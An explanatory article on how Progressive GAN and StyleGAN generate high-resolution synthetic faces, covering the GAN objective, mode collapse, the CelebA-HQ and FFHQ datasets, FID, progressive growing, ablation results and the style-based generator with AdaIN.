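# Progressive GAN and StyleGAN: high-resolution synthetic faces and what the networks learned about human appearance

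## How two competing networks learn to make faces

Progressive GAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 are neural networks that produce photographic portraits of people who do not exist. Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA posted them in October 2017, December 2018 and December 2019. Each can make faces at 1024×1024 pixels, enough to show single hairs. All three are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Their information about human appearance came from a training procedure and two collections of photographs, with no hand-written rules about noses or skin. Judging whether the faces are copies, or whether such a network has learned what a face is, therefore requires examining that procedure and those photographs.

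### The generator, the discriminator and the objective

A GAN is a pair of networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. In NVIDIA's face models, the code has 512 numbers and the image has a little over three million (1024 × 1024 pixels, with three colour values each). The discriminator takes an image and returns a score for how real it looks. After training, researchers usually keep only the generator.

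Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, comparing the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Their objective is

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $z$ a latent code, $G(z)$ the image made from it, and $D$ the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many draws. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. Suppose the discriminator gives every photograph 0.9 and every fake 0.2. Then $V = \ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8 \approx -0.33$. If the fakes improve until the discriminator can do no better than give every image 0.5, $V$ falls to $2\ln 0.5 \approx -1.39$.

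For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives each image the score

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. An image three times as likely to come from the data as from the generator gets 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against this discriminator, $V$ reaches its minimum only when the two distributions are identical.

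The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Real training adjusts the parameters of finite networks, and Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, conceded that no theory then showed whether such training should converge. The formula also refers to the whole population of photographs, while training uses a finite set. A generator that reproduced the training photographs exactly, each equally often, would match that set perfectly, so the objective alone does not distinguish copying from generalisation, which means producing new images that fit the wider population. The 2014 paper warned that fully optimising the discriminator on a finite dataset would cause overfitting.

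### One training step

The original algorithm repeats the following cycle:

1. Draw a minibatch (a small batch that the networks process together) of latent codes, turn them into fakes, and draw an equal number of training photographs.
2. Score all the images with the discriminator. Compute the gradient, which gives for each of its parameters the change in $V$ that a small adjustment would cause, and move the parameters a little in the direction that raises $V$.
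3. Draw fresh latent codes, make new fakes and score them.
4. Hold the discriminator fixed. Trace the gradient back through it to the pixels of each fake, and from there to the generator's parameters, then move those a little in the direction that lowers $V$.

The discriminator can take several steps for each step of the generator, though the 2014 experiments used one. The cycle repeats many times. When Karras, Laine and Aila trained StyleGAN for *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), they showed the discriminator 25 million real images from a set of 70,000, so each photograph appeared about 350 times.

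Only the discriminator receives photographs. The generator learns from gradients, which indicate how to change its pixels to raise the score the discriminator gives them. Goodfellow saw this as one reason GANs resist overfitting, since the generator cannot copy photographs directly. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because a discriminator that had overfitted to individual photographs could still steer the generator toward them.

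In practice, the generator's half of the objective has to be changed. Early fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat in that range. When a fake scores 0.01, the slope of this term with respect to the discriminator's raw output, before conversion to a probability, has a magnitude of 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point. StyleGAN used this version on its main face dataset. Progressive GAN mainly used the Wasserstein loss, in which the discriminator gives open-ended scores and is trained to widen the gap between the average score for photographs and the average for fakes.

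### Mode collapse

In the basic setup the discriminator scores one image at a time, so nothing directly rewards the generator for variety. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator does best by turning every latent code into whichever image scores highest. This failure is called mode collapse, or "the Helvetica scenario" in older papers. Goodfellow suggested that it comes from the order in which the networks are optimized. The objective is to find the generator that does best against the strongest discriminator, but alternating small steps often behave as if the generator moved last, against a fixed discriminator. The discriminator then learns to reject the favoured image, and the generator shifts to another. In a two-dimensional toy example in his tutorial, the data form several clusters, and the generator cycles among them, producing one at a time and never all of them at once.

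Total collapse is rare, but partial collapse, in which many outputs share a colour scheme or show the same dog from different sides, is common. Collapse can also happen suddenly. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), who introduced Progressive GAN in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, saw collapses develop within about a dozen minibatches, usually after the discriminator overshot and the signals in both networks escalated.

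Mode dropping is harder to notice. The generator's images vary, but they rarely include some kinds of image found in the training data. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, showed that with an optimal discriminator the $\log D$ version penalizes implausible images very heavily and omissions very lightly. This fits what GAN users had noticed, that samples looked good but left out parts of the training data.

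### Why high resolution made training harder

Early GANs made small pictures. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, reached 128×128 pixels and noted that GANs struggled to keep larger images coherent, especially with varied training data. Karras and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the extra detail at high resolution, which makes it easier for the discriminator to tell fakes from photographs. They cited Odena's group for this, but that group had measured something slightly different, how well a classifier could name the object in a generated image. Samples at 128×128 were more than twice as recognisable as the same samples shrunk to 32×32. The inference still seems reasonable, since each added detail is another thing the generator can get wrong.

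A better discriminator can make it harder for the generator to learn. The generator learns only from the slope of the discriminator's score, and when the discriminator separates real and generated images perfectly, that score can be flat around both. Arjovsky and Bottou gave a geometric reason to expect this. A latent code of 512 numbers can produce a surface of at most 512 dimensions in an image space of three million. Real photographs probably lie on a low-dimensional surface too, and two such surfaces almost never coincide over any stretch, so a perfect discriminator exists even when the fakes look good.

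In one experiment, researchers trained an ordinary image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through its data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. Under the original objective, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates. Under the $\log D$ version, the gradient grew but became noisy, and using it to update the generator made the images worse.

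Large images also take up more of a graphics processor's memory, so fewer fit in a minibatch. Progressive GAN used minibatches of 16 images at resolutions up to 128×128 pixels, but only 3 at 1024×1024. When Karras and colleagues cut the minibatch from 64 to 16 in a test on celebrity faces at 128×128, the generated faces looked unnatural, and the average distance between small patches of real and generated images rose from 4.28 to 46.23 (lower is better).

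Batch normalisation probably caused part of the damage. This standard technique rescales a network's internal signals by their average over the minibatch, and in a small batch that average varies widely. Goodfellow gives an example where one batch came out entirely orange and another entirely green. When Karras and colleagues removed the normalisation layers and retuned other settings, the distance fell back to 8.07, so these changes largely offset the harm from small batches. Their main way of handling high resolution was progressive growing, which starts with tiny images and adds layers for finer detail.

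### The photographs: CelebA-HQ and FFHQ

High-resolution training also needs high-resolution photographs, and in 2017 the usual public datasets lacked them. Karras and colleagues built CelebA-HQ from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures taken from the web. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis (2018)* lists 202,599 images of 10,177 people in CelebA, with 40 yes-or-no labels per image, such as whether the person wears glasses. The original images ranged from 43×55 to 6732×8984 pixels, and some showed crowds.

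The NVIDIA team ran every image through one neural network that removes JPEG compression artifacts and another that enlarges pictures fourfold by filling in plausible detail, so some of the fine texture in these "real" images was generated by a neural network. Where the crop around a face ran past the edge of the photograph, they extended the picture by mirroring and blurring it. They then cut out a square, rotated so that the face came out upright. The square was centred a tenth of the way from the eyes to the mouth, and its side was the larger of 4 times the distance between the eyes and 3.6 times the distance from the eyes to the mouth. Finally, they ranked the results by an automatic sharpness measure and kept the top 30,000, about one in seven.

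FFHQ, short for Flickr-Faces-HQ, came with StyleGAN. It has 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with more variety than CelebA-HQ in age, ethnicity, background and accessories. The documentation of NVIDIA's *FFHQ dataset* lists the permitted licences: two Creative Commons licences that require attribution (one for non-commercial use only), two public-domain marks, and a US government licence. The photographers granted these licences, which doesn't mean the people in the pictures consented. Software found the facial landmarks, then aligned and cropped each face. Automatic filters removed some images, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk removed statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. The StyleGAN team trained on all 70,000 images, which complicates later tests for copying.

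These steps limit the variety of faces the network sees. The eyes sit in nearly the same place in every image. Tiny faces, upside-down faces and faces at the edge of a frame do not occur, and a face that the landmark software missed could not enter FFHQ. The team also trained on mirrored copies, which makes left and right interchangeable. The mix of people is narrow as well. *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes* (2024) repeats earlier estimates that FFHQ is 69% White and 4% African, and that CelebA-HQ is over 70% White.

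The training objective rewards resemblance to the dataset, whatever the dataset contains, so it does not penalize the generator for copying the dataset's flaws. When Karras and colleagues trained on the uncleaned CelebA images, the generator reproduced their blur and jagged edges along with the faces.

### Measuring the result

To compare generators, researchers need a number. The usual one is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They pass the training photographs and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, and record the activity of a late layer, which summarises each picture as a list of numbers called features. For each group they compute the mean of the features and their covariance, which captures how the features spread and vary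 together. With mean $m$ and covariance $C$ for the generated images, and $m_w$ and $C_w$ for the real ones,

$$\text{FID} = \|m-m_w\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Say the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the photographs, and mean 4 and standard deviation 1 in the fakes. The FID is $(4-5)^2 + (1-2)^2 = 2$. A fully collapsed generator that hit the mean exactly but made one image over and over would score $0 + (0-2)^2 = 4$, so the measure does register lost variety.

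Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging CelebA images with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and the score rose steadily as the damage increased. But FID can miss important failures. If half the photographs had a feature value of 3 and half had 7, a generator whose values formed a bell curve around 5 with the same standard deviation would score a perfect 0. A generator that returned the training set would also score 0. Scores from different datasets are not comparable, so an older GAN's score of 3 on ordinary CelebA does not show that it was better than Progressive GAN, which scored 7.30 on CelebA-HQ.

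FID has a further weakness for faces because Inception-v3 learned to recognise objects. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) mapped which parts of FFHQ-style images affect the score most. On average, these parts lay outside the face, often at accessories such as bow ties. *F?D* (2023) used 1,427 pairs of faces that differed in a chosen attribute and varied how common the attribute was. Inception's features were unusually sensitive to hats and, compared with other feature sets, barely sensitive to changes to the eyes. A low FID is therefore weak evidence about the faces themselves, although it is decent evidence that a set of portraits resembles the training set overall.

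### From the first GAN to StyleGAN2

- **June 2014:** Goodfellow and colleagues publish the first GAN, with small samples of handwritten digits, faces and objects.
- **2015:** LAPGAN builds larger images in stages with several GANs. DCGAN, a convolutional design that most later GANs follow, does it in a single pass.
- **October 2016:** Odena and colleagues generate 128×128 images across 1,000 categories of object.
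- **June 2017:** Heusel and colleagues introduce FID.
- **October 2017:** NVIDIA's team posts Progressive GAN and CelebA-HQ, and presents the work at a conference in 2018.
- **December 2018:** StyleGAN appears, together with FFHQ.
- **December 2019:** StyleGAN2 revises the design to remove visible flaws in StyleGAN's images.

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the usual image generators. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture remains.

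## Progressive growing: training from 4×4 to 1024×1024 pixels

To train Progressive GAN, Karras and colleagues first shrank their photographs to 4×4 pixels, which reduces a portrait to sixteen coloured squares, and trained both networks on those. They then doubled the resolution eight times by adding layers to the networks, ending at 1024×1024. By then the generator had already learned the broad layout of a portrait, and the new layers only had to add finer detail. The same paper introduced several smaller changes that keep training stable when memory limits require small minibatches. Both progressive growing and these changes contributed to the results, and later researchers found substitutes for both.

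### How the networks grow

Both networks consist mostly of convolutional layers. Each layer slides a small grid of weights, here usually 3×3, across its input and computes a new value at each position. It outputs a stack of feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern is present at each location.

The generator first turns the latent code into 512 feature maps of 4×4 values. It then repeats a block of steps that doubles the width and height by copying each value into a 2×2 square, then applies two convolutions. A final 1×1 convolution converts the feature values at each pixel into red, green and blue. The discriminator nearly mirrors the generator. It takes in pixels, applies two convolutions, halves the resolution by averaging, and repeats until it reaches 4×4, where its final layers compute the score.

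Each finished network has 23.1 million parameters, spread unevenly across its layers. About 90% of the generator's parameters are in layers that work at 32×32 or below, while the block that takes the image from 512×512 to 1024×1024 has only about 7,000.

LAPGAN had used a separate GAN for each resolution, but Karras and colleagues used a single pair of networks and added some of their layers later in training. The older layers stay trainable throughout, so they can still adjust after new ones are added.

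A new layer starts with random weights, and plugging it in at full strength would disrupt the layers that already work. The team therefore faded each block in with a weight $\alpha$ that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Going from 16×16 to 32×32, for instance, works like this:

1. The generator makes a 16×16 image by its old route and enlarges it to 32×32 by copying pixels. It also makes a 32×32 image through the new block. Its output is the blend

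$$x = (1-\alpha)\,\text{up}(x_{16}) + \alpha\, x_{32}$$

2. The discriminator blends in the same way. One route sends the 32×32 image through its new block. The other shrinks the image to 16×16 and feeds it to the old entry layer. The deeper layers receive the two results mixed in the proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.
3. The training code blends the photographs too, mixing each 32×32 photograph with a copy of itself that has only 16×16 detail.

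The third step matters because a half-faded generator produces images with weak fine detail. If the photographs were fully sharp, the discriminator could reject fakes on sharpness alone. For example, if a 2×2 square of pixels has brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40, all four become their average, 25, at the lower resolution. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the blended values are 21.25, 23.75, 26.25 and 28.75. The contrast within the square drops from 30 to 7.5, a quarter of the original, which matches the weight on the generator's new layers.

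### The schedule

Karras and colleagues measured training progress by the number of photographs shown to the discriminator, counting repeats. They trained at 4×4 for 800,000 images. For each doubling of the resolution, they used 800,000 images to fade in the new block and another 800,000 to let the networks stabilize. The $k$-th doubling therefore begins after $0.8 + 1.6(k-1)$ million images. The step to 1024×1024 is the eighth doubling, so its layers begin to fade in after $0.8 + 1.6 \times 7 = 12$ million images.

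| Resolution | Fade-in begins (million images) | Fade-in ends (million images) | Minibatch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | – | – | 16 |
| 8×8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 16×16 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 32×32 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 64×64 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 16 |
| 128×128 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 256×256 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 14 |
| 512×512 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 6 |
| 1024×1024 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 3 |

CelebA-HQ has 30,000 photographs, so the discriminator had gone through the whole collection about 400 times before the generator produced anything at full size. The last stages were also slow because the minibatches shrank from 16 images to 3. At 3 images each, a phase of 800,000 images took about 267,000 minibatches instead of 50,000.

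Progressive growing helps, according to Karras and colleagues, because it acts as an implicit curriculum. A network that trains at full size from the start has to learn head shape and hair texture at the same time, whereas a growing network has usually learned head shape before it starts training on hair texture. Their measurements at 128×128 fit this explanation. With growing, the coarsest scale reached its best match to the photographs very early and stayed there, and the finer scales levelled off one after another as their layers were added. Without growing, all the scales improved more or less together.

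Karnewar and Wang (2019), in *MSG-GAN*, connected the method to Arjovsky and Bottou's point that the distributions of real and generated images barely overlap. Growing first matches the two distributions at low resolution, where there are fewer dimensions, then starts each higher resolution from weights that already produce some overlap. This is plausible because a 4×4 colour image has only 48 values, fewer than the 512 in the latent code, so generated images at that size need not lie on a thin surface that misses the real ones.

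### Minibatch standard deviation

To counter mode collapse, Karras and colleagues gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in the current minibatch differ. Near the end of the discriminator, they computed the standard deviation of each feature at each location across the minibatch and averaged these deviations into a single number. They then added a feature map filled with that number, the 513th map at the 4×4 stage.

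Suppose a minibatch has four photographs and two features. The first feature has values 2, 2, 6 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2. The second has values 3, 3, 5 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The extra map contains their average, 1.5, everywhere. If a collapsed generator makes the same face four times, both deviations are 0, so the map is 0 everywhere. The discriminator can learn that a value near 0 indicates fakes, and the gradient then pushes the generator toward more varied output.

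The method has no parameters to learn and no settings to tune, but it is crude. One average cannot distinguish between kinds of variety, so more variation in backgrounds could in principle offset a complete lack of glasses. At 1024×1024, the average also comes from only three images.

The evidence that minibatch standard deviation helps is modest. In one test, the team trained small networks on images that stack three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They used very weak discriminators because modern GANs otherwise cover all 1,000 easily. They then counted how many combinations appeared in 25,600 generated images. With the weakest discriminator, minibatch standard deviation raised the count from 857 to 881, but results varied by about 40 to 50 between runs, which is more than the gain. With a slightly larger discriminator, the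 count rose from 887 to 918.

### Equalised learning rate and pixelwise normalisation

Karras and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with two simpler devices because they thought GANs needed normalisation mainly to stop the two networks from driving each other's signals ever higher.

Equalised learning rate concerns the size of the weights. A unit with many inputs needs small weights, or its output will be too large. The usual practice is to start each layer with random weights of a suitable size. Karras and colleagues instead started every weight from the same distribution, with standard deviation 1, and had the network divide by a constant for each layer whenever it used them:

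$$\hat{w}_i = w_i / c$$

By the usual rule, $c$ is the square root of half the number of inputs per unit. A 3×3 layer with 512 input feature maps has 4,608 inputs per unit, so $c = 48$. The first convolution at 1024×1024 has 32 input maps, so each unit has 288 inputs and $c = 12$.

The training algorithm, Adam, rescales each gradient by its typical size, so each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the weight's size. Under ordinary initialisation, weights would be about 1/48, or 0.021, in the first layer and about 1/12, or 0.083, in the second. A step of 0.001 would change them by 4.8% and 1.2% respectively, so one learning rate could be too high for one layer and too low for another. With equalised learning rate, the stored weights in both layers are about 1, and the same step changes each by about 0.1%.

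Pixelwise normalisation limits the generator's signals directly. After each 3×3 convolution, the generator takes the list of feature values at one pixel and divides it by its root mean square:

$$b_{x,y} = \frac{a_{x,y}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\left(a_{x,y}^{j}\right)^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $a_{x,y}$ is the list of features at pixel $(x,y)$, $N$ is the number of feature maps, and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. If two features are 3 and 4, their root mean square is $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$, and dividing by it gives about 0.85 and 1.13. Features of 30 and 40 give the same result, so the signal cannot keep growing from layer to layer. The paper describes this as scaling to unit length, but the formula gives a length of $\sqrt{N}$, which makes no practical difference. The team was surprised that such a heavy constraint did no apparent harm. On most datasets it changed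 the results little, but it stopped the signal from growing out of control when that began to happen.

### Measuring patches with sliced Wasserstein distance

Karras and colleagues wanted a measure that would respond to texture and colour as well as to outright collapse, so that they could see which changes helped. An existing measure, MS-SSIM, compares generated images only with one another. At 128×128, their baseline scored 0.2854 and their best network 0.2828, nearly the same, although the best network's faces were plainly better.

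Their alternative compares small patches of real and generated images at several scales. It splits each image into a Laplacian pyramid. The lowest level is a 16×16 version of the picture, and each higher level holds only the detail that appears when the resolution doubles. At each level, they took 128 patches of 7×7 pixels from each of 16,384 images, or about 2.1 million patches per level. Each patch has three colour channels, so it is a list of 147 numbers, which they standardised using the mean and standard deviation of each channel.

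The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into another. Calculating it takes a lot of computation in 147 dimensions, but in one dimension it only requires sorting both collections and pairing the values in order. If the real values are 1, 4 and 6 and the generated ones are 2, 3 and 9, the paired differences are 1, 1 and 3, which average about 1.67. The sliced version projects all the patches onto a line in a random direction, computes the one-dimensional distance, and repeats this for 512 directions. The score for that level is the average of these distances.

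Unlike FID, this measure does not depend on a network trained to recognise objects. It also reports each scale separately, so it can show that a generator gets colours right and fine texture wrong. But a 7×7 patch at a fine level covers a tiny part of a face, and only the coarsest level captures much about how the parts fit together. A portrait with mismatched earrings, or with two eyes looking in different directions, could therefore score well.

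### The ablation

Karras and colleagues ran an ablation to estimate what each of their changes contributed, adding them one at a time to a published training setup that used the Wasserstein loss. They used the original CelebA faces and a set of bedroom photographs, both at 128×128. To make the differences easier to see, they chose a smaller network and stopped training after 10 million images, except in the last row. The distances below are averages over the four pyramid levels, multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

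| Setup, each row adding to the one above | Minibatch size | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 64 | 9.28 | 11.25 |
| Progressive growing | 64 | 4.28 | 7.60 |
| Smaller minibatch | 16 | 46.23 | 49.52 |
| Old normalisation removed, settings retuned | 16 | 8.07 | 6.54 |
| Minibatch standard deviation | 16 | 7.04 | 6.48 |
| Equalised learning rate | 16 | 4.39 | 4.02 |
| Pixelwise normalisation | 16 | 3.56 | 4.01 |
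| Larger network, longer training | 16 | 2.96 | 3.31 |

The clearest evidence for progressive growing is that it more than halved the distance on faces, from 9.28 to 4.28, before any of the new stabilising methods were added. Cutting the minibatch to a quarter of its size then raised the distance to 46.23. Together, the stabilising methods brought it down to 3.56, slightly better than before the cut. Without them, growing would have been little use at 1024×1024, where minibatches are smaller still.

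Among the named methods, equalised learning rate made the largest difference, cutting the average distance by more than a third on both datasets. Pixelwise normalisation helped with faces but had no measurable effect on bedrooms. On faces, minibatch standard deviation cut the distance at the coarsest level from 11.84 to 5.71 but raised it at the finest level from 9.20 to 13.94, a difference the average hides. It still beat minibatch discrimination, an older and more elaborate method with the same purpose, which worsened the average to 9.84. The final drop to 2.96 came from a bigger network and more training.

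Each row's result in the ablation also depends on the changes made in the rows above it, and growing stays on from the second row down. No row has all the stabilising methods without growing, so the ablation does not show how well those methods would have done together at a fixed resolution. The digit-stacking test does separate the effect of growing from that of the other methods, though only on tiny images. With the weakest discriminator, the new normalisation raised the count of combinations from 640 to 857, while growing, added last, changed it from 881 to 860. Karras and colleagues concluded that growing neither helps much nor hurts at that size.

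### Training at full size without growing

A few months later, another group trained a GAN on CelebA-HQ at 1024×1024 from start to finish, with neither growing nor any of NVIDIA's other stabilising methods. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, relied on a penalty on the discriminator's slope:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\right]$$

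The term $\nabla D(x)$ measures how quickly the score changes as the pixels of a photograph change, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A toy GAN with one parameter in each network shows why the penalty helps. All the real data sit at 0, the generator outputs a number $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is $\psi x$. The discriminator pushes $\theta$ toward 0, but its slope $\psi$ is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots and has to come back. With infinitely small training steps, $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant, so the two parameters circle the solution forever. The penalty shrinks $\psi$, which makes them spiral inward instead.

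Mescheder and colleagues also found that the Wasserstein loss with its usual gradient penalty, the combination Progressive GAN uses, does not converge in this toy problem. They were puzzled that it works so well in practice, and suggested that training may circle the solution closely enough to still produce good images.

Their run used minibatches of 24 and about 300,000 iterations on four consumer graphics cards. They showed sample faces but gave no FID for them, so the experiment shows that stable training at this size was possible without progressive growing, but not that the quality was equal.

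Karnewar and Wang made the missing comparison by training a network that produces images at every resolution from the start. It passes all of them to a single discriminator, so gradients reach the coarse and fine layers at once. Built on Progressive GAN's architecture, it did nearly as well as Progressive GAN on faces, with an FID of 8.02 against 7.79 on CelebA-HQ and 8.36 against 8.04 on FFHQ. In three comparisons on smaller or more varied datasets, including one of 8,000 flower pictures, their approach did better than the growing networks they trained themselves. They also objected that growing adds too many choices, since each resolution may need its own training length, learning rate and fade-in period.

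Progressive growing was therefore one good way to settle coarse structure before fine detail, but by 2019 it was no longer the only one. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019), the StyleGAN2 paper, dropped growing because it caused visible flaws, while trying to keep the coarse-to-fine order.

The stabilising methods stayed in use longer, but they too proved replaceable. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) removed minibatch standard deviation, equalised learning rate, the normalisation of the latent code and most of the other special features from StyleGAN2. On FFHQ at 256×256, FID worsened from 7.52 to 12.46. A new loss lowered it only to 11.65, but newer convolutional designs then lowered it to 7.05. After full training, the simplified network reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2.

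Because Huang and colleagues removed ten features together, the rise to 12.46 does not show how much any one of them contributed. Equalised learning rate seems to have made a much higher learning rate possible, since without it they had to cut the rate fifty-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.00005. They also dismissed minibatch standard deviation as a weak cure for missing variety, citing the rise from 857 to 881. In their digit-stacking test, the standard GAN loss with two slope penalties covered 693 of the 1,000 combinations, while a loss that scores each fake relative to a real image, with the same penalties, covered all of them. Their network was much stronger than the deliberately weakened ones of 2017, so the two sets of counts are not directly comparable, but the result supports their view that the loss matters more than the added statistic.

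### Speed, cost and the finished faces

Growing the network also saves time, because small images take less computation to process. On a single Tesla P100 graphics card, a growing network processed about 6.4 million images in 96 hours. Karras and colleagues extrapolated that a network trained at 1024×1024 from the start would need about 520 hours, or 5.4 times as long.

That ratio compares the number of images processed and doesn't directly measure the quality of the faces. The appendix gives phases of 600,000 images for this test. If the run followed that schedule from 4×4, it was still at 128×128 after 6.4 million images and had not reached the slower, higher-resolution stages. The comparison at 128×128 is a fairer test of how long each method takes to reach equal quality. There, progressive growing cut total training time roughly in half and also ended with a better match to the photographs.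 The team estimated that it generally made training two to six times faster, depending on the final resolution.

The researchers trained the full CelebA-HQ network on eight Tesla V100 cards for four days, until they could see no further improvement. That is equivalent to 32 days on one card, and the documentation that Karras and colleagues released with their code gives a similar figure of about a month on a single V100 with the original settings. Revised settings in the same release cut this to about two weeks, or two days on eight cards.

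The finished network scored an FID of 7.30 on CelebA-HQ. Later papers usually quote 7.79, from the StyleGAN paper, in which Karras and colleagues used the Progressive GAN setup as their baseline. The sliced Wasserstein distance averaged 5.44 over seven levels. The match was best at the levels from 32×32 to 128×128, with distances of about 3 to 3.6, and worst at the coarsest level (7.22) and the finest (7.48), so both the overall composition and the pixel-level texture still differed from the photographs. The Progressive GAN paper also shows some generated faces beside their nearest neighbours in the training data, as a check for copying.

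Progressive growing also worked with a least-squares loss, producing faces at 1024×1024. But this version was less stable, tended to lose variety late in long runs, and needed extra noise inside the discriminator to keep it under control.

Karras and colleagues wrote that "there is a long way to true photorealism". The networks were poor at producing scenes that made sense, for example at making the right objects straight or curved, and the finest texture needed work. Still, they felt that convincing realism might now be within reach, especially for the faces in CelebA-HQ.

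## The style-based generator

Progressive GAN feeds the latent code only into the generator's first layer, whereas StyleGAN uses it to adjust every layer. Karras and colleagues adapted the method from style transfer, in which a network redraws a photograph in the style of a painting. The new design lets a user combine the pose of one synthetic face with the colouring of another. Image quality also improved, although most of the measured gain on FFHQ came from retuning the old design.

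### From latent code to portrait

StyleGAN's generator has two parts. The mapping network converts the latent code $z$ into a second list of numbers, $w$, and the synthesis network uses $w$ to make the picture. One face comes about like this:

1. The program draws $z$, 512 random numbers from a bell curve, and rescales them so that their root mean square is 1.
2. The mapping network passes them through eight fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all 512 inputs plus a constant. After each layer, negative values shrink to a fifth of their size. The result is $w$, which also has 512 numbers.
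3. Each of the synthesis network's 18 layers receives a copy of $w$. A learned affine transform (again a weighted sum plus a constant) turns it into that layer's style, which consists of one scale and one offset for each feature map.
4. The synthesis network starts from a block of 4×4×512 numbers that is the same for every face. Two layers work at 4×4, two at 8×8, and so on up to 1024×1024, and each adjusts its feature maps with its own style.
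5. As in Progressive GAN, a final convolution turns the last feature maps, here 16 of them, into colours.

The numbers in the starting block all begin at 1, change during training and then stay fixed, so they hold no information about any particular face. All differences between StyleGAN faces come from the styles and from random noise that the network adds at each layer. Karras and colleagues at first also fed the latent code into the first convolution, as in a traditional generator, and were surprised to find that the network no longer benefited from this input.

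Each of the first eight layers has 512 feature maps and needs 1,024 style values, while each of the last two has 16 maps and needs 32. Affine transforms with about 5.2 million parameters turn the 512 numbers in $w$ into 10,176 style values across all the layers. The mapping network adds 2.1 million parameters, but dropping the old input layer removes 4.2 million, so the generator grows only from 23.1 to 26.2 million.

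The mapping network is there because $z$ has to follow a fixed bell curve, whereas $w$ can follow whatever distribution training produces. The network affects both how cleanly the space W separates facial attributes and the FID score. On FFHQ, the finished design scored 5.06 with no mapping network, 4.60 with one layer, 4.43 with two and 4.40 with eight, so most of the benefit came from the first two layers. Deeper mapping networks tended to make training unstable, so the team trained theirs at a hundredth of the usual learning rate.

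### Adaptive instance normalisation

Bialecki and Viehmann, in *PyTorch implementation of the StyleGAN Generator*, rebuilt the generator to run with NVIDIA's trained weights. In their code, each layer applies a convolution, adds noise, shrinks negative values, and then applies the style through adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). The first layer has no convolution because the constant block takes its place.

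AdaIN treats each feature map separately:

$$\text{AdaIN}(x_i, y) = y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i-\mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Here $x_i$ is one feature map, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and standard deviation over all positions, and $y_{s,i}$ and $y_{b,i}$ are the scale and offset from the style. Suppose a 2×2 feature map holds 3, 9, 11 and 17. Its mean is 10 and its standard deviation is 5, so normalising it gives −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If the style has a scale of 3 and an offset of 2, the layer outputs −2.2, 1.4, 2.6 and 6.2. The style has changed the feature's average strength and its contrast, but the feature is still weakest and strongest in the same places.

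Huang and Belongie introduced the operation in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). They measured the mean and standard deviation of each feature map for a painting and imposed them on the feature maps of a photograph. If one map responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, a painting full of such strokes gives it a high mean. The photograph's map then gets the same high mean but keeps its own layout.

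Huang and Belongie also tested whether these statistics carry style. Earlier researchers had found that style-transfer networks learn better when they normalise each image separately than when they use batch normalisation, and thought this was because it removes differences in contrast. When Huang and Belongie gave all the training images the same contrast, the advantage remained, but it became much smaller when they gave the images roughly the same style.

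StyleGAN computes the scale and offset from $w$ instead of from an example painting. Karras and colleagues kept the word "style" for these values, although in a face generator they also control features such as head pose, which people don't usually call style.

### Why each style controls one convolution

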